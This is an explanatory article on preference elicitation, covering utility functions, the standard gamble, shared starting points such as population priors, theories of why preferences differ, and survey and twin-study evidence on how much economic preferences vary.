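# Differences in user preferences and the limits of shared starting points for preference elicitation

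## Preferences, elicitation and shared starting points

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants by asking questions or observing their choices. Decision analysts do it before advising a client, doctors before recommending a treatment, and recommender systems and AI assistants before suggesting a film or booking a trip. An elicitor is the person or program that finds out the preferences and then recommends or decides.

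In decision theory, the best choice for a person depends on how likely each result is and how much the person values it. The values are harder to obtain than the probabilities, for which an elicitor can consult experts or data. Chajewska and Koller (2013) point out in *Utilities as Random Variables* that there are no experts to ask about values, because each person may value the same results differently.

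An elicitor can start by assuming nothing and asking about everything, or by assuming that a new person resembles other people and correcting that assumption as answers come in. *A Survey of Preference Elicitation* (Dennis and Healey, 2005) gives the usual advice that common preferences can in some situations serve as "a reference or starting point", but that the elicitor must still be ready to deal with each user individually. How compatible these two pieces of advice are depends on heterogeneity, the extent to which preferences differ from person to person.

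### Preferences, utility and trade-offs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation: somebody prefers X to Y. Liking tea counts as a preference only if it means liking tea better than something else, such as coffee. In *Preference Handling*, Brafman and Domshlak call the things a person compares "outcomes", whether they are flights, cameras or medical results, and treat preferences as an ordering of these outcomes from more to less desirable.

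Theorists usually also assume that preferences are complete and transitive. Completeness means that a person can compare any two outcomes, if only to call them equally good. Transitivity means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, which lets an elicitor infer the third comparison without asking for it. Real people satisfy neither assumption perfectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighboring cups, so a drinker is indifferent between each cup and the next, but may much prefer the first cup to the last. Incomplete preferences are less of a problem, because a person who already knows which of five objects she likes best doesn't need to rank the other four.

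A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. If only the order matters, any numbers in the right order will do. Someone who chooses tea over coffee has revealed which has the greater utility, but, as the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* observes, it is much less clear how anyone could discover that tea has twice the utility of coffee. Strength of preference matters as soon as results are uncertain, because a person must then weigh a small chance of something very good against a large chance of something tolerable. Some authors use "value function" for choices with certain results and "utility function" for a function that also reflects attitudes to risk. Dennis and Healey note that the literature often mixes the two up, and here "utility function" covers both.

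Most outcomes have several attributes. A flight, for example, has a price, a departure time, an airline and a number of stops. Ordering outcomes is easy when only one attribute matters. Among identical phones from equally good shops, people take the cheapest. When several attributes matter, people have to trade some of one for more of another, and Brafman and Domshlak say this is where ordering even two outcomes becomes hard mental work.

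A common way to simplify the work is to assume that utility is additive, so that the utility of a flight is a sum of separate parts:

u(flight) = u₁(price) + u₂(duration) + u₃(stops)

If a person's preferences are assumed to be a sum of scores for each attribute, the elicitor can ask about each attribute separately and about the trade-offs between them. The assumption fails whenever a person's ranking on one attribute depends on another. Brafman and Domshlak describe a car buyer who prefers a Toyota to a BMW among cheap cars and a BMW to a Toyota among expensive ones. No sum of a price score and a brand score can reproduce that ordering.

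### The standard gamble

The classical method for measuring strength of preference is the standard gamble, which goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1940s work on expected utility. It measures how much a person wants something by the risk they would take to get it.

The elicitor starts by fixing the best possible outcome at utility 1 and the worst at 0. For any outcome o in between, the elicitor offers a choice: o for certain, or a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst with probability 1 − p. The elicitor then varies p until the person cannot choose between the two. At that point the certain outcome and the gamble have the same utility, so

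u(o) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) gives a typical medical version. The patient imagines living with a condition that restricts her activities in specified ways. She is asked whether she would take a single dose of a new drug that would cure her with probability p and otherwise cause a painless death. If she would take it at 95 percent, would not at 85, and cannot decide at 90, her utility for living with the condition is 0.9.

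Getting that one number took at least three unpleasant questions. The number also depends on the order of the questions. An elicitor who works down from high probabilities in small steps can arrive at a different figure from one who jumps between high and low probabilities. Chajewska and colleagues remark that answers are most reliable far from the point of indifference and least reliable close to it, which is awkward for a method meant to locate that point.

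### Why elicitors do not simply ask everything

Chajewska and Koller also worked with a decision model for prenatal testing in which a woman's utility depends on five attributes: the type of test (three possibilities), whether the fetus has Down's syndrome (two), whether and how she loses the pregnancy (three), what she knows about the fetus's condition (three), and whether she can have a later successful pregnancy (two). These combine into 108 outcomes, which they reduced to 66 by simplifying the model and removing very unlikely outcomes. Elicitation in this field covered about ten outcomes an hour, so a full interview would take more than six and a half hours. Practitioners also told them that inconsistent answers become much more frequent after the first few questions, as people tire. A full interview would therefore produce a complete utility function of doubtful quality.

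Assuming additivity shortens the interview, but the analyst must still ask several questions about each attribute. Chen and Pu (2004), in *Survey of Preference Elicitation Methods*, describe a procedure from the decision theorists Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, using the example of a client looking for an apartment. The client considers two attributes: the walk to work, from 0 to 60 minutes, and the size, from 10 to 30 square meters. The analyst first asks for the "midvalue" of the walk, the time at which shortening the walk from 60 minutes to that time is worth as much to the client as shortening it from that time to zero. The client answers 40 minutes. Further questions split the two resulting ranges in the same way, at 48 and 15 minutes, and the analyst checks whether the answers are consistent. The analyst then repeats the process for size.

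In the last step, the analyst asks the client to trade off distance against size by saying how short a walk would make the smallest apartment as good as the largest one an hour away. The client answers about 20 minutes, adding "I feel awfully woozy about that." From this answer the analyst computes weights of 0.61 for distance and 0.39 for size, which are more precise than the client's guess justifies. With n attributes, the procedure needs four questions for each attribute and n − 1 trade-offs, or 5n − 1 questions in total. Ten attributes therefore require 49 questions, and the procedure also depends on the additive form being correct.

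Viappiani, Faltings and Pu (2011), in *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions*, call this sort of questioning "cognitively arduous" and add that even professionals give incomplete and inconsistent answers if they lack training in it. They also describe how a badly placed question can lead people to state a preference they do not have. For example, a student who wants unfurnished housing may say "apartment" when asked whether she would like a room, a studio or an apartment, because apartments are more often unfurnished. The search then steers away from the unfurnished studio that would have suited her best. Dennis and Healey give a similar example of a traveler with $300 to spend on flights to New York and back. Asked for his limit on the outward ticket, he halves his budget and says $150, which rules out a $275 trip made up of a $200 flight there and a $75 flight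 home.

Eliciting preferences may be difficult partly because people have not formed them yet. Some philosophers and psychologists hold that people construct their overall preferences when asked, rather than recalling them from memory. On that view, a long questionnaire partly creates the preferences it measures, and so does any starting point the elicitor offers.

How much effort people will accept depends on the setting. Brafman and Domshlak distinguish between online shoppers, who will give little time and cannot be trained, people configuring a system they care about, and clients who face a hard decision with a professional analyst's help. Only these clients are at all likely to complete anything like the full procedure.

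A good decision rarely requires full knowledge of a user's utilities. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, which treats elicitation as a series of decisions made with incomplete information, gives two reasons. Some outcomes cannot occur in the situation at hand, so their utilities are irrelevant. Knowing other, relevant utilities would barely improve the decision, and the elicitor can skip them if the improvement doesn't justify the effort of learning them.

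An elicitor has to make assumptions about whatever it does not ask. Additivity is an assumption about the form of a person's preferences. The alternative, which Chen and Pu trace through a second group of systems, is to fill in the missing answers from what other people want.

### Three kinds of shared starting point

The crudest way to borrow preferences is to assume the same set, called reference preferences, for everybody before asking anything. The Automated Travel Assistant, a flight-selection program described in Chen and Pu's survey, took the traveler's cities and approximate dates and assumed a preference for low prices, fewer stops, and few different airlines on one trip. It then displayed three good but clearly different trips, along with the cheapest trip and the best non-stop one. Travelers, including those with unusual priorities, could criticize these trips, and the program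 revised its estimate of their preferences in response.

Clinicians have used reference preferences in ways that left less room for objection. Chajewska and colleagues report that clinicians often applied a single "universal" utility function to all patients because interviewing them took so much work. One result, at the time they wrote, was a recommendation that all women over 35 have prenatal testing. The tests carried a risk of miscarriage, and in the researchers' model the best choice depended heavily on how a woman felt about that risk and about having a child with Down's syndrome. They concluded that a universal recommendation is rarely suitable for all women. They analyzed a decision model and did not follow patients, but their reasoning is hard to dispute where attitudes differ that much.

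A default is the option or setting that applies unless the person changes it. A booking site that ticks "direct flights only" in advance has set a default. The tick works the same way whether the designers chose it because they believe most travelers like direct flights or because those flights earn a higher commission. Reference preferences are a belief about what people want, and an elicitor can use them to rank options nobody has thought of yet, whereas a default settles only one choice. The literature blurs the two. Chen and Pu call the travel program's built-in assumptions "default preferences", though by the definitions used here they are reference preferences.

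The most informative starting point is a population prior, a probability distribution over a new user's preferences that the elicitor estimates from other people. Chajewska and colleagues propose building one from the databases of utility functions that medical centers already collect for cost-benefit studies. In Chajewska and Koller's version, the population consists of several groups, each with its own typical utility function and its own variation around it. The elicitor does not know in advance which group a new patient belongs to.

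A population prior adds to reference preferences a measure of how much preferences vary across people. An elicitor with only an average cannot tell whether a new user is probably close to it, and so cannot judge whether a question is worth asking. With a measure of variation, the elicitor can skip the matters on which nearly everyone agrees and ask about those on which people differ. This is most useful at a cold start, when the elicitor has observed nothing about the user.

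Chen and Pu have a reservation about borrowing preferences from other users, even when the elicitor then refines the borrowed profile. They argue that if people work out what they want by answering questions, a system that skips most of the questions gives them less chance to do so, and they are unlikely to understand or accept its recommendation. They do not test this argument with an experiment.

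### Reference preferences and reference points

Shared starting points could be confused with reference points, a term from psychology. In prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, a reference point is the level from which a person counts gains and losses. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) argue that people offered a $20 bet on a coin toss think of winning $20, losing $20 or staying as they are, rather than of their total wealth after each outcome, and that their current position is usually the reference point. Tversky and Kahneman (1991) extended the idea to choices without risk. People weigh losses more heavily than gains, so moving the reference point can reverse a person's preference between the same two options.

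A reference point is part of how one person evaluates outcomes, whereas reference preferences are an elicitor's assumption about everybody. The two can interact. A traveler who finds the direct flight already selected may see the connecting flight as a loss of two hours, partly offset by a saving. If the connecting flight had been selected instead, the same traveler might have seen the direct flight as a loss of money.

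### A flight-booking example

The calculations below use the example of an assistant that books flights for travelers it knows nothing about. One route has two flights that differ only in price and duration. The direct flight costs $60 more and saves two hours. The right choice therefore depends only on v, the dollar value the traveler places on an hour. The time saved is worth 2v, so the direct flight is better when 2v is greater than 60, which is true for anyone who values an hour at more than $30.

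Travelers value an hour at $45 on average, but two populations with this average can differ in heterogeneity. For example, the standard deviation, which measures how far people typically are from the average, might be $5 an hour in one population and $20 in the other. If values follow a bell curve in both, about two thirds of travelers value an hour at between $40 and $50 in the first population and between $25 and $65 in the second. The second range includes people whom the connecting flight would suit better.

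All three kinds of starting point lead the assistant to book the direct flight here: reference preferences of $45 an hour for everyone, a default of "direct unless the traveler objects", and, if the assistant asks nothing, a population prior with a mean of $45. But only the prior differs between the two populations. Its spread determines how much travelers lose when the assistant books by the average and how far one traveler's answer should move the assistant's estimate.

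## Theories of why people's preferences differ

On the example route, one traveler pays $60 more for the direct flight and another takes the connection. They may care about different things, or about the same things but differ in income, health or information. Economists, philosophers and psychologists offer different explanations, which would lead an elicitor to ask different questions.

### Stigler and Becker: shared tastes, different prices

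Stigler and Becker (1977) take the most radical position in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, arguing that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". They compare tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which are the same for everyone. They want economists who see two people behave differently to keep looking for a difference in prices or incomes instead of attributing the behavior to taste.

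Stigler and Becker argue that people share the same tastes for what they produce with the goods they buy, rather than for the goods themselves. In their model, a household combines purchases, time and skills to make "commodities" such as music appreciation or social distinction, and its utility depends on these. A commodity has no market price, but it has a shadow price, which is what it costs the household to produce one more unit. In this account, people share a utility function but face different shadow prices, so some buy opera tickets and others never do.

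Music is their main example. The amount of appreciation a person gets is

M = M(t, S)

where t is time spent on music and S is "music capital", the training and experience that make listening rewarding. Music capital grows with education and with past listening. Suppose an hour is worth $30 to two people, and an hour of music gives a newcomer one unit of appreciation and a trained listener three. A unit then costs the newcomer $30 and the trained listener $10, so the trained listener consumes more of it. If she consumes more than three times as much, she also spends more hours listening, and an observer would say that she has a stronger taste for music. On Stigler and Becker's account, she has the same taste and a lower price.

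Heroin works in the opposite direction. The commodity is euphoria, and each use reduces how much of it a person can get from later doses, so its price rises. Someone whose demand for euphoria barely responds to price will take more and more heroin while enjoying it less. Stigler and Becker explain customs in a similar way. When the world changes, older people may keep their old ways because they have fewer years to benefit from learning new ones, even if they want the same things as the young.

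Some evidence fits the theory. In Italian survey data described in *Demand*, people who make music themselves have broad listening habits, whereas those who do not tend to keep to popular music. But the people who took up an instrument may already have loved music. Stigler and Becker accept that nobody can prove their thesis directly and ask readers to judge it by its usefulness. They also say they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart. The lack of one is a serious gap, because accumulated experience better explains how a liking grows than why it began. Becker's *Accounting for Tastes* (1996) later added social influences as a second stock of capital alongside personal experience.

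Under the theory, people with identical tastes for commodities should still buy different goods if their incomes and skills differ, so an elicitor has no reason to recommend the same thing to everyone. A traveler who could earn $50 in an hour should pay for the direct flight, which saves two hours, and one who could earn $20 should not. An elicitor who accepted this would ask about circumstances, such as earnings and whether the traveler can work on board. Turning the answers into a recommendation is difficult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that household production functions, the rules that link goods to commodities, are very hard to determine. An elicitor may find it easier to ask which flight the traveler wants.

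### Harsanyi's universal function and Broome's objection

The economist John Harsanyi came to a universal utility function from another problem, that of comparing one person's benefit with another's. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, imagines having a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and wondering which friend would enjoy it most. The friends have different utility functions, but something must explain the differences. He names genes (whose influence twin studies try to estimate), education and life experience. He collects these characteristics of person i in a list Rᵢ and writes

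Uᵢ(Aᵢ) = V(Aᵢ, Rᵢ)

where Aᵢ stands for the resources available to the person and V for the psychological laws that turn resources and characteristics into utility. Because R contains everything that makes people's utilities differ, V is the same for everybody.

Harsanyi admits that we know very little about V. He expects people to make their worst errors when they judge people from very different cultures. He also thinks there may be no way to tell whether admirers of an esoteric form of abstract art enjoy it or are deceiving themselves.

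Several economists concluded that people would share the same preferences if the options they compared included personal characteristics as well as living conditions. Kenneth Arrow proposed counting the ability to enjoy wine as a good, along with the wine itself. Everyone should then rank whole packages of conditions and characteristics alike. Serge-Christophe Kolm called this shared ranking a "fundamental preference".

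Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, argues that this is a mistake. He imagines a person whose preferences between comfort (c) and excitement (e) depend on age (t):

U = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e

As the person gets older, comfort counts for more. With 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement, U rises from about 3.79 at age 25 to 3.99 at age 75. This rise does not show that the person likes getting older, because multiplying U by 100/t gives a function that ranks every combination of comfort and excitement as U does at each age, yet falls from about 15.2 to 5.3 over the same fifty years. Age determines which preferences the person has, but neither function shows whether the person would rather be old or young.

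V is likewise a single function that describes many rankings, one for each set of causes. Broome says he would rather be an academic with an academic's characteristics than a financial adviser with an adviser's characteristics. He expects an adviser to prefer the reverse. Broome knows that his career shaped his values, but he still relies on them when he compares the two lives.

Broome considers another argument for agreement. If you took on all of another person's characteristics, nothing of you would remain, so how good that life would be can't depend on who imagines it. Rational and well-informed people should therefore rank lives alike. He replies that lives contain different sorts of goods, and that no objective scale fully ranks amounts of one against amounts of another. He suspects that those who expect agreement assume a good life consists of one thing, such as happiness. *The meaning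 of "fundamental preferences"* (Kolm, 1995) lends this some support, since it calls these preferences "eudemonistic", meaning that they concern happiness.

Hammond (2013), in *Extending the Original Position*, partly answers Broome by suggesting that theorists could define "ethical types" that both cause a person's preferences and are among the things the person ranks. But Broome had already granted that one thing can play both roles, and Hammond says his own argument does not show that everyone would then have the same preferences. Greaves and Lederman (2018), in *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, find that extended preferences make more sense than critics had supposed, but do not consider them a promising way to compare people's well-being.

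Broome's objection seems right, but the practical part of Harsanyi's idea still holds. If age, education or experience helps to cause preferences, an elicitor can use it to predict them. The prediction is an estimate of what a particular person wants, so a 75-year-old who turns out to love excitement should get it, even if the function predicted otherwise.

### Values, beliefs, needs and circumstances

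Two people can choose differently without disagreeing about what ultimately matters. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi gives the example of Ron, who has pneumonia. Medicine A is the best treatment, but Ron wrongly believes that B is, so he asks for B. He wants to get well, just as a better-informed patient would, and differs from that patient only in his belief about the medicines. Harsanyi calls Ron's wish for B his actual preference and distinguishes it from his informed preference, the one he would have if he knew the facts and made full use of them, which is for A.

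Different needs can also lead to different choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks may depend on whether she wants to heat a room or build a shelter. Even a trivial difference in circumstances can change what someone chooses. *Preferences and the Explanation of Social Behavior* (Freese, 2008) describes someone who prefers chocolate ice cream but takes vanilla because the chocolate scoop has half melted.

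Harsanyi uses Sigmund Freud as an example of a difference in values. During his last illness, Freud refused strong painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to being unable to think clearly. Harsanyi presumes that most patients would keep taking them. No further medical fact would settle the matter, and Harsanyi holds that a doctor has to accept the patient's considered judgment.

An elicitor can partly separate these sources by changing one thing at a time. If Ron changes his mind when he learns which medicine works, his belief explained his choice. If the ice cream customer switches when someone offers her a fresh scoop of chocolate, her circumstances explained her choice. A difference that remains when people have correct information and equal circumstances is more likely to be a difference in values. Freese warns against expecting a clean separation, because the boundaries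 between preferences, beliefs and emotions are blurred. For example, someone may choose vanilla because she likes the taste, thinks it's healthier or dislikes brown food.

Separating values from factual beliefs matters most when an elicitor borrows preferences from other people. If most patients in a database shared Ron's mistake, a doctor who copied their choices would copy the mistake too. The elicitor should base a starting point for values on choices people made with good information, and get the facts elsewhere.

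### Preferences constructed during the asking

All these explanations assume that a person has preferences before anyone asks about them. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* reviews two decades of experiments that cast doubt on this. A standard theory of choice requires "procedure invariance", meaning that equivalent ways of asking should reveal the same preference, but people regularly violate it.

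Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein ran one of the experiments in a Las Vegas casino. Players considered two bets with 25-cent chips. The safer bet gave an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The riskier bet gave a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Each is worth 9 chips on average. Players first chose between the bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose each bet about equally often, but 87 percent of those who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one.

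According to Slovic, preference reversals occur because a question about price draws attention to the amounts of money, whereas a choice gives more weight to the chance of winning. In a later experiment, he and his colleagues replaced cash prizes with prizes such as a dinner for two, and reversals fell from 41 to 24 percent. When choosing, people also favor the option that is better on whichever attribute seems most important. Given two highway safety programs, 67 percent of people chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the programs equally attractive, and only 4 percent of their answers implied a preference for that program.

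The economists David Grether and Charles Plott designed experiments to discredit the finding of preference reversals. They used special incentives and put economists in charge, but the reversals persisted. Later researchers eliminated them in markets with repeated trades, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, conditions under which few patients or travelers make decisions.

Slovic adopts the view of John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson that people work out their preferences on the spot, using strategies that depend on the task, rather than reading them off a "master list" in the mind. He limits this claim to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as surgery, jobs and homes, so people may still have settled views about tea and coffee.

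If this is right, an elicitor cannot just record an answer. Slovic and his colleagues compare the designers of a good survey to architects, who help build a defensible statement of values, rather than archaeologists, who uncover what is already there. The philosopher Douglas MacLean similarly argues that doctors help form patients' preferences by explaining the options, and should do so consciously but without dominating. A travel assistant could ask both whether someone would pay $60 for the direct flight and how much two hours are worth to them. If the answers conflict, it should tell the traveler, because averaging them would hide the conflict.

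### Stable dispositions and experience

The marketing researcher Itamar Simonson accepts that people construct some preferences but thinks his field has exaggerated how many. Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift set out his case and largely agree with it in *The Synthesis of Preference* (2008). Simonson argues that people also have inherent preferences, stable dispositions that "reside within a person over an extended period, even before being tested". He argues that experimenters have often picked methods likely to produce striking effects, and that most studies look only at immediate effects. Even his opponents Bettman, Mary Frances Luce and Payne wrote in 1998 that people have firm and stable preferences for some objects.

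Kivetz and colleagues add that many context effects depend on stable preferences. For example, adding an option that is clearly worse than one of the others can make that other option more popular, but only if people already know which is worse. They cite a model by Amos Tversky and Simonson that combines the two views:

V(x, S) = v(x) + θ g(x, S)

Here v(x) is the stable value of option x, g(x, S) is the effect of seeing x in the set of options S, and θ is the weight of that effect. If θ is zero, people have the master list that Slovic rejects. The larger θ is, the more an answer depends on how the elicitor presents the options.

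It is difficult to estimate how much of a single decision comes from a stable preference and how much from the situation. Simonson gave the example of a pillow he liked immediately, and Kivetz and colleagues ask whether it awakened a dormant preference or whether something in the shop created the attraction. They suggest that stable preferences often concern broad qualities rather than particular products. A child who has never eaten chocolate may already be inclined to like sweet things. A computer buyer may have always wanted speed but have no opinion about processors until the moment of purchase. An elicitor that takes this view would ask about the user's broad aim and work out the technical details itself.

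Experience may turn constructed preferences into stable ones. In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) compare two parents choosing a stroller. A first-time parent cannot tell whether a heavy stroller is good because it is steady or bad because it is hard to push, while an experienced parent knows she wants a light one. To study how preferences become stable, the researchers paid 84 students to listen to unpleasant noises, about which nobody was likely to have settled preferences. The noises varied in loudness, length and the number of points students earned for listening, and points determined most of the pay.

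In one experiment, one group of students only read descriptions of noises, and another also heard them. Two more groups chose between pairs of noises. In one group's pairs, one option was obviously better, while the other group's pairs involved a real trade-off. All the students then compared ten new noises in every possible pair. Preferences stabilized fastest in the group that had faced real trade-offs. In two further studies, making a choice and repeating choices also increased stability. These results concern a few attributes in a laboratory, and a stable preference may not serve the person well. Still, they suggest that a few hard choices can help a newcomer more than a long description of the options.

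The right elicitation method depends partly on the person. A weekly commuter can probably say what she would pay to avoid a connection, and her past bookings are good evidence. Someone planning a first long flight may need to compare several real itineraries before he can give a meaningful answer. An elicitor who pools their answers to measure how much preferences differ will mix lasting differences between people with differences that the questions produced.

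## Surveys and twin studies of how much preferences differ

How well a shared starting point fits people depends on how widely their preferences vary and how much of that variation an elicitor could predict from easily learned facts, such as age or country. Economists have measured both the variation and its predictability for attitudes to risk, delay and other people. More recently, AI researchers have done the same for the answers people want from AI assistants.

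### The Global Preference Survey

The Global Preference Survey covers about 80,000 people in 76 countries, which hold around 90 percent of the world's population. Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018, *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*) added its questions to the 2012 Gallup World Poll, which interviews a representative sample of typically about 1,000 people in each country. They measured patience, willingness to take risks, altruism, trust, positive reciprocity (returning favors) and negative reciprocity (punishing unfair treatment).

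The researchers chose their questions by running experiments with real money and keeping the survey items that best predicted people's choices in them. To measure patience, for example, interviewers asked people to make five hypothetical choices between a payment today and a larger one in a year. After each answer, they raised or lowered the later payment to estimate the amount at which the person would value the two equally. This is a simple form of adaptive elicitation, in which each question depends on the earlier answers. Respondents also rated their own willingness to wait on an 11-point scale.

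The table shows how much of the variation in each preference lies between countries, and how much country, age, sex and self-rated math skill together explain.

| Preference | Between countries | Country, age, sex and math skill |
|---|---|---|
| Patience | 13.5% | 17% |
| Risk taking | 9.0% | 17% |
| Positive reciprocity | 12.0% | 13% |
| Negative reciprocity | 7.0% | 11% |
| Altruism | 12.3% | 13% |
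| Trust | 8.2% | 11% |

For any of the six preferences, roughly four fifths of all pairs of countries have averages that differ by more than chance would explain. But about 90 percent of the variation is between people in the same country, so where someone lives is a weak predictor of how patient or generous they are.

Age, sex and math skill don't add much. Subtracting the first column from the second suggests that they contribute about 8 percentage points for risk taking and about 1 for altruism. The subtraction is rough because the two calculations do not use exactly the same respondents. An elicitor that used all four characteristics to guess someone's willingness to take risks would have a typical error only about 9 percent smaller than one that guessed the world average for everyone.

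The sex difference in risk taking is well established but almost useless for predicting individuals. Women are less willing to take risks than men in 95 percent of the countries, by 0.17 standard deviations on average. A gap of that size between two equally large groups accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation. If willingness to take risks follows a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen woman will be more willing than a randomly chosen man about 45 percent of the time. Age matters more than sex, since by the model's estimates a 70-year-old is nearly 0.6 standard deviations less willing to take risks than a 20-year-old.

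Some of these patterns differ between countries. Women are less patient than men on average, but this holds in only 68 percent of countries, and the difference is statistically significant in 32 percent. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, patience rises and then falls with age, while elsewhere it only falls. An elicitor that learned the pattern in one country could therefore make worse guesses if it applied that pattern in another.

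### Measurement error

Some of the variation within countries is not variation in preferences at all. People misread questions, guess when they are tired, and give a different answer the next day. If each answer x is the sum of a stable preference t and an unrelated error e, then

variance of x = variance of t + variance of e

so answers always vary more than the preferences behind them. Two people with identical preferences will often look different.

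Asking twice makes it possible to separate the two. The stable preference affects both answers, whereas the errors on the two occasions are unrelated. If the errors are equally large each time, the correlation between the first and second answers equals the stable share of the variance:

correlation = variance of t ÷ variance of x

Suppose the flight assistant asks many travelers what an hour is worth to them, and the answers have a standard deviation of $20. It asks again a month later, and the two sets of answers have a correlation of 0.5. Half the variance is then stable, and the standard deviation of the stable differences between travelers is $20 × √0.5, or about $14. Averaging each traveler's two answers would raise the stable share of the variance from a half to two thirds, and averaging four would raise it to four fifths.

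In the Global Preference Survey, errors mostly cancel out in country averages of a thousand people, so almost all of the error ends up in the variation within countries. Dividing the share of variation between countries by the correlation between repeated answers corrects for this. Falk and colleagues say this correlation is typically 0.5 to 0.6 for single questions like theirs. At 0.55, the share of variation in patience that lies between countries rises from 13.5 to about 25 percent. Even at 0.33, which they consider very conservative, the share would be 41 percent, and most of the variation would still be within countries.

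The same correction makes personal characteristics look somewhat more useful. Country, age, sex and math skill explain 17 percent of the variation in risk taking before the correction and about 31 percent of the stable variation after it. If the elicitor used these characteristics instead of the world average to guess a person's stable preference, the typical error would be about 17 percent smaller, compared with 9 percent without the correction. Most of the uncertainty would remain.

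Repeating a question removes only the errors that change from one occasion to the next. If the form of a question sways people, as in Slovic's preference reversals, someone who answers it twice may be swayed in the same way both times, and the researcher will count the effect as a stable preference. Asking the question in a different form the second time would help to reveal the effect. If a long time passes between the two answers, the researcher may also mistake a real change of mind for error.

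### Loss aversion among students and other adults

*Looming Large or Seeming Small?* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2024) found that only about half of American adults are loss averse, meaning that they weigh losses more heavily than gains. Earlier studies, mostly of students, had classed 70 to 90 percent of participants as loss averse. Loss aversion, which Kahneman and Tversky documented, would otherwise be an obvious candidate for a reference preference.

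They used a standard model in which a gain of x dollars has value x^ρ and a loss of x dollars has value −λx^ρ. The exponent ρ reflects general attitudes to risk, and λ is the weight on losses relative to gains. Someone with λ above 1 is loss averse, and someone with λ below 1 is "loss tolerant", meaning that losses count for less than equal gains.

In the simplest test, people could accept or refuse a coin toss that would win them $10 or lose them $12. Although the bet loses a dollar on average, 60 percent of a representative sample of 1,000 adults took it, compared with 28 percent of 437 students at the University of Pittsburgh. Beforehand, 87 experts had predicted 31 percent for the students, which was nearly right, but only 30 percent for the general population.

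The researchers then estimated λ for each person with 20 adaptive questions. They started from an assumed average λ of 2.3, which is considerable loss aversion and so worked against the main finding. The method still classed 57 percent of the adults as loss tolerant, compared with 32 percent of the students. A ten-question version classed 47 percent of the same adults and 55 percent of an earlier sample of 2,000 as loss tolerant, compared with 22 and 16 percent in two student samples.

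One reason for doubt is that participants may have been careless about losing points that the researchers had just given them. But a model that allowed for this fitted the choices very poorly. The same adults were also cautious when they could not lose anything, with only 39 percent preferring an even chance of $15 or nothing to a certain $5.90. Those who were loss tolerant in the survey were also more likely to have gambled recently in real life.

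The choice of questions may also explain why earlier studies missed loss-tolerant people. Chapman and colleagues point to a previous study of a general population that offered people 56 gambles, none of which lost money on average, so nobody could show much loss tolerance by accepting them. A narrow set of options can therefore hide differences between people, even though error exaggerates them.

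Personal characteristics predicted λ poorly. Cognitive ability alone predicted 4 percent of the variation in λ (the square of their correlation, 0.20), education alone just under 3 percent (0.16) and income alone 1 percent (0.10). Age and sex each predicted less than half a percent. In every demographic group the researchers examined, more than 40 percent accepted the losing coin toss. Combinations of characteristics can predict better. Among the 138 adults who were under 35 and had a college education, 31 percent were loss tolerant, almost the same as among the students.

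Measurement error accounts for some of this weakness. When the earlier sample answered the ten questions again about six months later, the correlation between the two estimates of λ was 0.38. If the longer questionnaire were no more reliable than those ten questions, cognitive ability would predict about 10 percent of the stable variation in λ instead of 4 percent. Of the people classed as loss tolerant in the first survey, 71 percent were classed that way again in the second. An elicitor that treated one short test as final would often misclassify people, but one that assumed everyone is loss averse would be wrong for about half of them.

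### Twin studies

Researchers use twin studies to estimate how much of the variation in a preference is associated with differences in genes, and how much with upbringing or individual experience. Identical twins share all their DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings, a greater similarity in preferences between identical twins suggests that genes influence those preferences.

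Researchers usually divide the variation into three parts: genes (A), the environment that siblings share (C), and everything particular to one person (E). In the simplest version, with r_I as the correlation between identical twins and r_F as the correlation between fraternal twins,

A = 2 × (r_I − r_F)
C = 2 × r_F − r_I
E = 1 − r_I

If willingness to take risks correlates at 0.40 between identical twins and 0.25 between fraternal twins, genes account for 30 percent of the variation, shared environment for 10 percent and individual experience for 60 percent.

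Measurement error distorts these shares, because an error that affects only one twin looks the same as the effect of an experience that only one twin had. Suppose that 40 percent of the variation in the example is error. *The Heritability of Economic Preferences* (Kettlewell, Tymula and Yoo, 2023) cites a study that found roughly that share for risk preferences in experiments. Without the error, genes would account for 50 percent of the remaining variation, shared environment for 17 percent and individual experience for 33 percent, about half its original share.

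Earlier estimates for risk differed widely. Cesarini, Dawes and colleagues (2009), in *Genetic Variation in Preferences for Giving and Risk Taking*, attributed about 20 percent of the variation to genes, while *Heritability of Attitude Toward Economic Risk* put the figure at 57 percent. When Kettlewell and colleagues combined the earlier studies that measured people's choices, the average was 25 percent for risk (95 percent confidence interval 20 to 30) and 38 percent for patience (16 to 59).

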